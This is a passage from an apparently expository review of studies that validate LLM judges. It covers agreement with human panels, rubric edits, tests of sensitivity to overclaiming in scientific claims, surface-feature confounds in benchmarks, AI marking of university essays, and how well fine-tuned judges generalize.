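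Averaging more judges reduces their individual errors but not the ones they share. With five judges, the angle for linguistic acceptability fell from 75.4° to 67.6°, still larger than the 64.4° for a single person. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that no number of similar judges would reach a single person's level on the first two rubrics. This seems too pessimistic, because they assume that each extra judge adds a fixed fraction of the previous judge's improvement, while under the usual formula for averaging correlated scores the gains shrink more slowly. By that formula, a very large panel of similar judges would correlate with one person at 0.207/√0.356, or 0.35, for linguistic acceptability and at 0.40 for hallucinations. Two people correlate at 0.36 on both. But a large panel of people would correlate with one more person at about 0.60, so even an unlimited number of similar judges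 would be a poor substitute for a human panel.

The judges seem to do worse on a second data set, of health advice in three languages. When choosing the better of two answers, they had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. But the human ratings came from a merged pool, so we can't tell how well people agreed with each other. In the researchers' examples, the judges rewarded medical completeness, while people valued advice that was affordable and reassuring. Fine-tuning changed the angles very little.

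The contrast between subjective and checkable rubrics held in all three subject areas, but it rests on only one checkable rubric. Judges reached 85% to 92% of human agreement on that rubric, task quality, and 49% to 66% on the other two. Classifying hallucinations as subjective is also debatable, since a careful rater can usually check whether an answer contains a false claim. The low agreement between people on hallucinations might mean that they didn't check. If so, the judges could have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with people.

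### The same judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

| | Average fall from exact agreement to kappa | Range of kappa across judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 39 points | 0.38–0.51 |
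| JudgeBench | 24 points | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 10 points | 0.62–0.90 |

Norman and colleagues attribute the fall to chance agreement. This explains nearly all of it on RewardBench, where a judge with 95.6% agreement should have a kappa of about 0.91 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.898. On MT-Bench, much of the fall probably comes from the pairs that people called a tie, which the percentages leave out.

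The ranking of judges changed a lot between benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, because only 0.035 of kappa separates 5th from 17th place on MT-Bench. But Llama's weakness on JudgeBench is real. It picked the correct answer in 66% of the pairs it was scored on, compared with 96% for Gemini, even though the two were within a point of each other in exact agreement on MT-Bench. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could therefore end up with one that is poor at recognizing correct answers.

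Qwen 3 8B was not the only highly repeatable judge that also had position bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability of 0.988 on MT-Bench, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict in 12% of pairs there and 22% on JudgeBench.

### Clearer rubrics

Disagreement among judges may just mean that the rubric is vague. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to repair rubrics on this assumption, without human ratings. They split each rubric into small criteria and found those that five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria, using examples of the disagreement. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

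On SummEval, the targeted edits raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits left it almost unchanged at 0.572. Agreement with the experts did not improve, as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other data sets, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria set in advance. On all three data sets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after the targeted edits than after the control edits, though these differences could be due to chance.

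The likely reason is that a vague criterion can be read in several ways, and an editor without human ratings can't know which one the raters used. The editor picks one reading, and all five judges follow it. The test is limited, however, because the experts had scored the summaries years earlier, under the original instructions rather than the clarified rubric. New raters using the clarified rubric might have agreed more with the judges, and perhaps with each other. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreement to find the vague criteria and a small set of human ratings to decide what those criteria should mean.

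### Items with several defensible ratings

Some items have no single correct rating, no matter how clear the rubric is. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies hide this by making raters choose one option. They compare this forced choice with a response set, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

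Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think it clearly is, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 40 think either answer is defensible. Under forced choice,

share answering yes = 0.30 + 0.40 × share of the undecided who pick yes

Suppose 30% of raters think a comment is toxic, 30% think it isn't, and 40% are undecided but have to choose. If a quarter of the undecided pick yes, the total is 40% and the majority label is "not toxic". If three-quarters do, the total is 60% and the label is "toxic", although nobody's opinion of the comment has changed. A judge that shares the raters' view of the comment will therefore look wrong if it settles doubtful cases differently from them, while one that settles those cases the same way will look right even if it misjudges the clear cases a little more often. We can't detect this from forced-choice labels, because many combinations of firm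 and undecided raters produce the same 40%.

Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate toxicity and found that the judge selected by common methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several defensible ratings. They add that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, since it corrects a judge towards a single human label per item. A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

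### What would decide between the three views

The two SummEval panels pose the hardest problem for the view that agreement with people is enough. A model that imitated the crowdworkers could pass a replacement test against them and still be unable to tell a good summarization system from a bad one. Qwen2.5-32B, which agrees far better with the experts, would fail the same test. Supporters of the view can answer that evaluators should choose a good panel, but then they need evidence other than agreement that the panel is good. Llama's results are a separate problem for them, because its agreement with preferences did not carry over to correctness.

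These studies give less support than they might seem to for the view that judges can agree with people without measuring the construct. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the judges agreed with each other but not closely with people, so an ordinary comparison with human raters exposed the problem. Narayanan's larger judges agreed more closely with the experts, but their scores remained unrelated to the crowdworkers', which is hard to explain if the judges were just learning what raters in general prefer. The judge's scores did follow summary length, but removing the effect of length lowered the share of variation explained by system only from 0.395 to 0.369.

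New human ratings can be reliable and still unrelated to what the evaluator wants to know, which complicates the view that each use of a judge needs its own evidence. An evaluator who collected five crowdworkers' ratings for every new use could end up adjusting a good judge to match ratings that measure the wrong thing. And if task quality behaves similarly in health, finance and everyday life, evaluators may be able to reuse more evidence across subjects than the strictest form of this view allows.

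Existing data can provide little more evidence on this question. Narayanan checked 13 data sets used to validate judges and found that only SummEval has two identifiable panels rating the same items in enough detail to repeat the analysis. HelpSteer2, for example, publishes only the three ratings that agree best out of as many as five, which removes much of the disagreement.

A better panel would separate the effect of raters' expertise from the effect of seeing other raters' scores. Researchers could take 300 answers from several systems and plant known errors in some of them. Twelve experts and twelve trained non-experts would rate every answer under the same instructions, which the judge would also receive. Six raters in each set of twelve would work alone, three to identify the disputed answers and three to supply the scores. The other six in each set would work in two separate groups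 of three and see their group's scores before a second round. Everyone would mark all the ratings they found defensible as well as their first choice, and the researchers would publish each person's scores from both rounds. This design would require 7,200 first-round ratings per criterion, compared with 12,800 in SummEval, counting one rating per person for each summary.

If the judge caught the planted errors and agreed with the raters who also caught them, that agreement would be good evidence of validity. If it agreed with those raters on ordinary answers but missed the errors, it would be relying on something that merely correlates with accuracy. Repeating the study in a second subject would show how much of the result holds there. The design works for accuracy and consistency because researchers can plant faults that nobody disputes. They can't do this for originality, so the panel could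 only show which group of people the judge resembles.

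## Do judges respond to substance or to surface features?

Researchers can test a judge by planting a known error in an answer to see whether its score falls, or by changing only the wording to see whether its score stays the same. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge has to pass both tests. Earlier studies had often run the second, by changing the length, format or order of answers, but Chen and colleagues found none on text judges that combined the two.

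### The paired test

An edit preserves the construct if the correct verdict stays the same, and changes the construct if the correct verdict changes. For a given judge,

S = share of construct-preserving edits after which its verdict stays the same

R = share of construct-changing edits after which its verdict changes

S is the judge's invariance and R is its construct sensitivity. A perfect judge scores (1, 1).

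A judge that passes every text without reading it keeps the same verdict after every harmless edit, so its S is 1, and after every edit that ought to change the verdict, so its R is 0. It would also get a perfect result on any test for sensitivity to length or formatting. A judge that changed its verdict after any edit would score (0, 1), and one that tossed a coin for each text would score (0.5, 0.5). The average of S and R is 0.5 for all three judges, which is why Chen and colleagues report both numbers instead of combining them.

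Whether an edit changes substance or only surface features depends on what the judge is meant to measure. Making a sentence more formal, for example, is a surface change if the judge is scoring accuracy but a substantive one if it is scoring tone. The size of the edit doesn't determine which it is, because replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false, while a complete rewrite can leave the claim unchanged.

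Chen and colleagues study whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, a construct for which small edits are easy to define. They separate two ways of overclaiming. Scope edits make a claim cover more cases, and strength edits make it more certain or emphatic about the same cases. Suppose researchers tried a flood-forecasting method in one river basin in wet winters and got promising but mixed results. A careful claim would be "In wet winters, the method may improve flood forecasts in this basin."

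| Edit | Edited claim | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | "The method may improve flood forecasts in this basin in wet winters." | No |
| More formal wording | "In wet winters, the method may enhance the forecasting of floods in this basin." | No |
| Wider population (scope) | "In wet winters, the method may improve flood forecasts in all basins." | Yes |
| Hedge removed (strength) | "In wet winters, the method improves flood forecasts in this basin." | Yes |
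| Intensifier added (strength) | "In wet winters, the method may substantially improve flood forecasts in this basin." | Yes |

A judge that accepts the original should also accept the first two versions and reject the other three.

### What seven judges noticed

People decided which edits changed the correct verdict. In an early version of the study, a language model helped decide, and it rejected all 12 strength edits. Each time, it acknowledged that the claim had changed but said the change didn't matter. A test set built that way would have kept only the changes that a model could already recognize as important.

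In the final version, one family of models wrote the edits, a second checked that the facts stayed the same, and models from other families served as judges. Three annotators compared the sentences in all 478 pairs without knowing which was the original, and two annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 pairs meant to change the construct and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

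Nearly all the pairs lost from the second group came from two kinds of edit that made a sentence longer. At first, much of the padding consisted of phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. A filter removed those phrases, but the annotators still disagreed, mainly because one of them thought that a more precise description changes what a sentence claims. (Extra detail causes a similar difficulty in scoring originality.) S therefore covers only format, formality and word order, and omits length, which is probably the best-known surface feature.

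The judges graded each sentence, and Chen and colleagues used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. A more sensitive cut-off makes a judge change its verdict more often after every kind of edit, which raises R and lowers S. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues gave each one a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope edits | R for strength edits | Same grade on repeating |
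|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 97% |
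| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 83% |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 32% of the edits that should have changed it and 5.5% of those that shouldn't have. They responded to overclaiming nearly six times as often as to a change of format or wording, but still missed it in about two-thirds of cases. A judge's repeatability is a poor guide to how well it detects these substantive changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time but detected more of them than any other judge, while Llama 4 Scout was almost perfectly repeatable and detected fewer than one in ten.

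R probably understates what the judges noticed, because an edit counts as missed if a judge changed its grade but not by enough to cross the cut-off. The last two judges in the table also have a higher S than necessary, and a more sensitive cut-off might have raised their R, though GLM had only two usable cut-offs. The study has no comparable human R, because the annotators saw the two sentences side by side while the judges graded each sentence on its own. Most of the seven judges are small or cheap models, and the strongest judges of late 2026 may well do better. The study covers four domains, but its published averages don't show whether the result differs between them.

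### Wider claims and stronger claims

All seven judges were better at detecting edits that widened a claim's scope than edits that made the claim stronger, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The average difference was 0.121, with an interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Sentence length doesn't seem to explain the difference. Scope edits tended to lengthen a sentence and strength edits to shorten it, but the judges graded longer sentences slightly more favorably, which should have made scope edits harder to detect.

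| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighboring subject | Scope | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |
| Word order | Harmless | 8.4% |
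| More formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Format | Harmless | 2.9% |

The judges were worst at detecting when a hedge had been removed, perhaps because nothing in the edited sentence shows that it used to contain a "may". This would be a serious fault in a judge that checks summaries of medical research, since a summary can keep every fact and still mislead readers about how certain the result is.

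The line between scope and strength is debatable. Dropping "in wet winters" from the flood claim makes it cover more seasons, so a reader could easily call that a scope edit, but Chen and colleagues count it as strength. Their split explains 40% of the variation between the seven kinds of construct-changing edit. Moving removed conditions to scope and restated observations to strength raises that to 50%. The difference between scope and strength edits is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 0.33 they predicted. They would have rejected their hypothesis if it had been below 0.10.

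In their abstract, Chen and colleagues also say that the two kinds of overclaiming respond in opposite ways when researchers tell a model to be accurate, but they have not tested this prediction.

### Labels that surface features can predict

Earlier validation studies did not reveal that judges miss so many changes. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the labels in those studies were too easy to match using surface features. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on three kinds of surface information: the length of an answer, counts of things such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and strings of three to five characters. The classifier had to predict which of two answers to the same prompt the data set marks as better, so guessing would be right half the time.

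The classifiers were right on 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the pairs in both RewardBench and its successor RewardBench 2, and 54.7% of those in RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues report this as 55% to 67% across five public sets, but the range covers only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers and no pairs. GPT-4 matched human votes on MT-Bench about 85% of the time, excluding ties, so surface features alone seem to give about half of GPT-4's gain over guessing. Some of that half may reflect content, since a five-character string can capture part of a technical term.

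These labels aren't necessarily wrong. A longer answer on MT-Bench may win because it explains more, or because people like long answers, and the data can't distinguish the two. But the result does change how much a judge's agreement with the labels is worth. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − surface classifier's agreement with the labels

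If people match a dataset's labels with a kappa of 0.60 and a classifier that uses only surface features reaches 0.35, only the 0.25 between them can be used to test whether a judge responds to more than surface features. If that difference is near zero, even very high agreement with the labels doesn't show that the judge responds to substance.

Length cues are hard to remove. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench was meant to control length by keeping the better answer no longer than the other. But in the released data, the better answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did better by including three levels of style for every pair, which makes style a poor clue to the right answer.

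Surface cues are strongest when a label records how somebody produced the text. If a developer asks a model for 1,000 careful answers and 1,000 that overclaim, and the two groups differ in length, length alone will separate them. In one such set, built by some of the same researchers, the classifier was right on 99.6% of pairs. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by aiming for similar lengths in Prometheus's training responses.

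These cues seem to be mostly specific to each data set. Of the 20 ways to train a classifier on one set and test it on another, only two involve comparable labels, and in those two its kappas were low, at 0.157 and 0.109. A judge fine-tuned on one set could still learn that set's cues instead of the construct, and some early fine-tuned judges did have superficial preferences.

Labels can correlate with length even when judges have no length bias, which helps to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of their judges. Yet in a data set related to the one just described, a rule based only on length matched the labels better than the judge did. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge that ignores length and is right 80 times has no length bias, but always picking the shorter answer would still be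 right 60 times. A benchmark can therefore be a weak test even if no judge has a length bias. If researchers measure bias against the raters' choices, a low figure can also hide a preference for long answers that the judge shares with the raters.

### Essay marks at three universities

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, tested for similar problems in the marking of student essays. The Cambridge-led team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays that 125 students had written for exams and coursework. They tried 27 prompts with each model, varying how much of the marking rubric the prompt included, whether it warned against bunching marks, and whether the model had to score separate criteria first. They used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the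 more accurate models. The table compares these combined marks with the official ones.

| | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap, out of 100 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

OpRaise reports overall rates of 35% to 65% for matching the degree class (first, upper second, lower second, third or fail). At Cambridge, the kappa was close to what the team would expect between two human markers, but it was lower at the other two universities.

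The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the spread of grades explains the difference. Grades varied least at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in exam halls, and most at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. If most essays deserve middling marks, a judge that gives only middling marks will often assign the right class. But a narrow spread normally lowers correlations, and Cambridge also had the highest correlation, so something else probably contributed.

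All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave essays that people had marked 75 several points less, and essays that people had marked 50 several points more. Some of this would happen with any second marker. Suppose the average mark is 62, and two human markers have the same spread but correlate at only 0.6. The first marker will have marked some of the essays given 75 too generously, so the second marker will give that group an average of 62 + 0.6 × 13, or about 70. Universities had moderated the official marks, which should reduce this effect but not remove it. The spread of the marks is better evidence that the models favour the middle, because a human second marker's marks should vary about as much as the first marker's, whereas the models' marks had only 0.47 to 0.82 of the human spread.

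The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or linked their ideas more explicitly. These relationships were small, and the strongest was with vocabulary. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to vocabulary than the other two models. Human marks had almost no relationship with any of these features. This is evidence against the explanation that good essays tend to be longer and richer in vocabulary, because human marks should then have shown the same pattern. However, human marks probably contain more noise, which may explain part of the difference.

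The University of Cambridge describes the models as "rewarding 'style over substance'", a stronger claim than these small correlations support. The team did not edit the essays, so we can't tell whether a student could raise their mark by padding an essay.

When the models marked the same essays again on different days, Claude and Gemini gave the identical mark at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. Quadratic-weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, well above the models' combined agreement with people at any of the universities.

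Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a different, smaller study. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They found the same pull towards the middle, but it was much stronger. They would expect ChatGPT to give about 66 to an essay that a person had marked 50, and about 67 to one that a person had marked 80. Only one person marked each essay, so the human marks were also uncertain. The 40-mark gap that Times Higher Education mentions is for one criterion, organization. The largest gap in an overall mark was 24.

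Kay and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 Instant gave higher marks when it marked essays one after another in the same chat. Its average overall mark was 73.4 in that setting, compared with 62.5 when it received only an essay and the rubric. The essays and the rubric were the same, so this is a large failure of invariance, and it has nothing to do with style. A university that marked some essays one way and some the other would be unfair to students.

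### A scoring system that ignored padding

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, report a much more encouraging result. They work for Acuity Insights, a company that runs a test of skills such as collaboration and problem-solving. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write a short answer about what they would do or what the people in it should have done. The answers in the study averaged 54 words.

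In Walsh and Ivan's system, OpenAI's GPT-5 models look for particular behaviors in an answer, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression formula converts these findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan developed the system with human ratings of 26,571 answers, then edited 545 of the answers and scored them again.

| Version of the answers | Average score | Should the score change? |
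|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | No |
| Sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | No |
| Scenario restated, making the answer 77% longer | 3.12 | No |
| Stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | Debatable |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 | No, if still readable |
| Rewritten at a reading level of about grade 3 | 2.89 | No |
| Rewritten at a reading level of about grade 13 | 3.22 | No |
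| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | Yes |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | Yes |

With Walsh and Ivan's system, padding an answer didn't raise its score, and repeating the answer lowered it slightly. In an earlier study of another automated scorer, repeating the text had raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale. Spelling errors had little effect until they made the text almost unreadable. Walsh and Ivan cite previous work in which spelling errors greatly affected the scores given by trained human raters, so their system may be better than people in this respect.

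These averages suggest high invariance and good construct sensitivity, but they can't establish either. If half the answers gained a point and the other half lost one, the average would stay the same even though every score had changed. S would reveal this because it counts each change. An answer to the wrong question is also a far cruder change than a missing "may", so a system that catches the first could easily miss the second.

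Writing style also had some effect. The average score differed by 0.33 between the simplest and the most complex versions, about twice the effect of the stock phrase. The simplest versions were also the shortest, so they may have lost some content. The system gave some credit for sensible remarks that didn't address the question. Answers paired with a different question on the same skill kept about two-thirds of their points above the minimum of 1. Walsh and Ivan had expected these answers to score higher than answers about a different skill, because they show some of the right behaviors. But a student could exploit this by giving a general answer about teamwork.

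### Vocabulary as part of the construct

In a test of English as a foreign language, vocabulary is part of what is being measured, so a scorer should take it into account. In a test of collaboration, vocabulary is irrelevant as long as the answer is clear. University essays fall somewhere between the two. A psychology student who writes "hippocampus" instead of "part of the brain" may be showing knowledge, but one who writes "elucidate" instead of "explain" is not. Both choices can increase the number of different words in an essay, so simply counting those words doesn't distinguish between them.

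A feature can be treated as superficial if changing it alone should not change the mark a qualified marker would give under the rubric. In a psychology essay, swapping "elucidate" for "explain" should make no difference, but replacing a precise term with a vague one might. OpRaise's human markers gave little weight to the overall range of vocabulary, though they may still have rewarded the correct use of technical terms.

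Walsh and Ivan's system seemed to ignore style while OpRaise's models did not, probably because the two systems arrived at their scores differently. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, since both studies used recent GPT-5 models. Walsh and Ivan had their models look for specific behaviors, which the formula then weighted, so the quality of the prose could affect the score only by changing which behaviors the models found. OpRaise's models produced an overall mark, sometimes after scoring the broader criteria of a university rubric. A criterion such as critical thinking leaves more room for fluent writing to influence the score. Checking a 54-word answer for a few behaviors is also easier than judging the argument of a full essay.

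Another difference is that Walsh and Ivan changed one feature at a time, while OpRaise looked at features that occur together in real essays. Its models may, for example, have rewarded detailed evidence more than the human markers did, and detailed evidence takes more words to present. Researchers could test this by padding the OpRaise essays or simplifying their vocabulary, then having both the models and people mark them again. If the models' marks hardly moved, length and vocabulary would only be correlated with something else that the models reward. If the models' marks changed and the human marks didn't, the surface features themselves would be affecting the score.

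## Do fine-tuned judges work outside their training data?

If a prompted judge scores fluent prose above sound argument, its developer can fine-tune it on examples of better scoring. Fine-tuned judges usually do well on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. It is less clear how well they do when the chatbots they score improve, or when they have to score a different quality.

### How developers train a judge

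*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to fine-tune a judge. The developer collects questions, has several models answer them, and gets a label for each answer or pair of answers from people or from a stronger model such as GPT-4. A prompt template sets whether the judge will grade one answer or compare two. The developer then trains a language model to produce the label, often with an explanation, when given the completed template.

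Labels are easier to collect when the questions have an answer key. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, had several models each answer the same mathematics problem 20 times. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. GPT-4o then wrote several judgements of each pair, and the answer key showed which judgements chose the correct answer.

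In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to reproduce GPT-4o's successful judgements. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it receives a successful and an unsuccessful judgement of the same pair, and training makes the successful one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning does not need GPT-4o's judgements. The judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, receives a reward if the verdict matches the label, and becomes more likely to reason in ways that were rewarded.

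The reward can also target a known fault. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a judge of the same name. The version with 8 billion parameters changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two answers. After they changed the reward to require a correct choice in both orders, the figure fell to 28.7%. But reinforcement learning alone may not be enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges also needed access to a stronger judge's reasoning.

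### Four early judges

Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus grades one, and Auto-J, which was trained on human preferences, does both. Each judge came with its own test set. The table's first three columns show the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last shows the Pearson correlation with the labels.

| | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
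|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

For the comparison tests, Prometheus graded the two answers separately, and the one with the higher grade was counted as its choice. When Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between the two answers directly, its accuracy was only 16% to 29%.

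The fine-tuned judges did worst when the task changed from comparing answers to grading them, or the other way round. They did better on each other's comparison tests. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM. GPT-4 did well on every test, though it also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests.

LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones, exposed a more serious weakness. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer is more attractive, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges were right on 16.5% to 46.8% of these pairs, compared with 64.2% to 76.6% for GPT-4. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the lowest scores suggest that the judges tended to choose the more attractive answer. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, since Prometheus can give both answers the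 same grade.

Naming the quality to be judged in the prompt usually made little difference to accuracy. Huang and colleagues had Auto-J and Prometheus check answers for false claims and toxic language, and had Auto-J choose the safer of two answers. They compared the judges' usual prompts with prompts that named the quality in question. In eight of nine comparisons, naming the quality lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points. In the ninth, Auto-J's accuracy at choosing the safer answer rose from 72% to 87%. If a judge is about as accurate whether or not the prompt names the quality, the prompt probably has little influence on what the judge scores.

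Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth the size of the smaller judges, as a plain classifier on each judge's data. It outputs a label and can't write an explanation. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, 72.3% on PandaLM's and 0.835 on Prometheus's, each close to or better than the original judge's score. On Auto-J's test it scored only 31.7%, perhaps because many of the texts were too long for it.

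Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. A general evaluator applies the criterion it is given, whereas a task-specific classifier has learned which kinds of text received which labels in its training data, so a new criterion doesn't change its judgments. A classifier can pass three of the four home tests, so a high score on those three can't show that a judge is more than a classifier.

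The judges' mistakes support this conclusion. On Prometheus's test, DeBERTa and two versions of the chatbot Vicuna, all trained on the same data, each correlated with the labels at about 0.83 to 0.85. If their errors were unrelated, their scores would correlate with each other at about 0.70, the product of two such correlations. They correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 instead, so the judges had learned many of the same mistakes. Their scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.62 to 0.63, about what unrelated errors would produce.

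These were small models trained on one or two tasks with fixed prompts, so the result may not apply to judges with broader training. Huang and colleagues suggest keeping such judges for cases similar to their training data. They measured a judge's confidence in each verdict, adjusted it for the confidence of the same model before fine-tuning, and sent the half of the cases with the lowest adjusted confidence to GPT-4. On the safety test, this raised JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.8% to 96.4%, close to GPT-4's 98.8%.

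### New questions and new answers

A fine-tuned judge can face new questions, new kinds of answer, or both. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues divided the models that answered the questions into a weaker group, whose models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems on a single attempt, and a stronger group, whose models solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three models as judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) on answers from one group or the other, using SFT, DPO or both. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and had to choose the right answer both times for a verdict to count as correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

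Their main measures are differences in accuracy:

FutureProof = accuracy on stronger models' answers − accuracy on weaker models' answers, for a judge trained on weaker models' answers

RefreshAdvantage = accuracy of a judge trained on stronger models' answers − accuracy of a judge trained on weaker models' answers, both tested on stronger models' answers

QuestionGen = accuracy on new questions − accuracy on training questions, with new answers in both cases

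The table gives the range across judges and training methods, calculated from the published accuracies. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

| Change in percentage points | Mathematics | Mathematics, before fine-tuning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −4.7 to −2.7 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| QuestionGen | −10.2 to +0.6 | −1.7 to +0.4 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

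The negative FutureProof values probably arise because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The judge models lost almost as much accuracy on stronger models' answers before any fine-tuning as they did afterwards, an average of 3.5 points in mathematics compared with 3.6. Singh and colleagues instead take the negative values as evidence that judges generalize poorly to stronger models.

RefreshAdvantage is a better measure of transfer because both judges face the same answers. In mathematics it averaged 4.1 points. Training on weaker models' answers had already raised accuracy on the stronger ones by an average of 19.3 points, so most of what the judges learned carried over. (The text of the paper credits the largest advantage, 7.6 points, to Mistral 24B with DPO. In the published accuracies, it belongs to Ministral 8B with SFT and DPO together, and Mistral's figure is 4.4.)

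The judges failed more clearly to transfer to new questions. After fine-tuning, they were 4.9 points less accurate on new mathematics problems than on problems from their training data, and the gap reached 10.2 points for Mistral 24B. Before fine-tuning, the models did about equally well on both sets. The new problems came from the same olympiad-style collection, so the subject had not changed. The judges may have memorized the answers to their training problems, which would help them check any later attempt at the same problem.

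Chatbots keep improving, so a developer may want to update a judge without retraining it from scratch. In continual training, the developer further trains a judge on newer models' answers after it has been trained on older models' answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO in mathematics. The table shows accuracy on stronger models' answers to new problems.

| Training answers | Weaker models only | Weaker, then stronger | Stronger models only |
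|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

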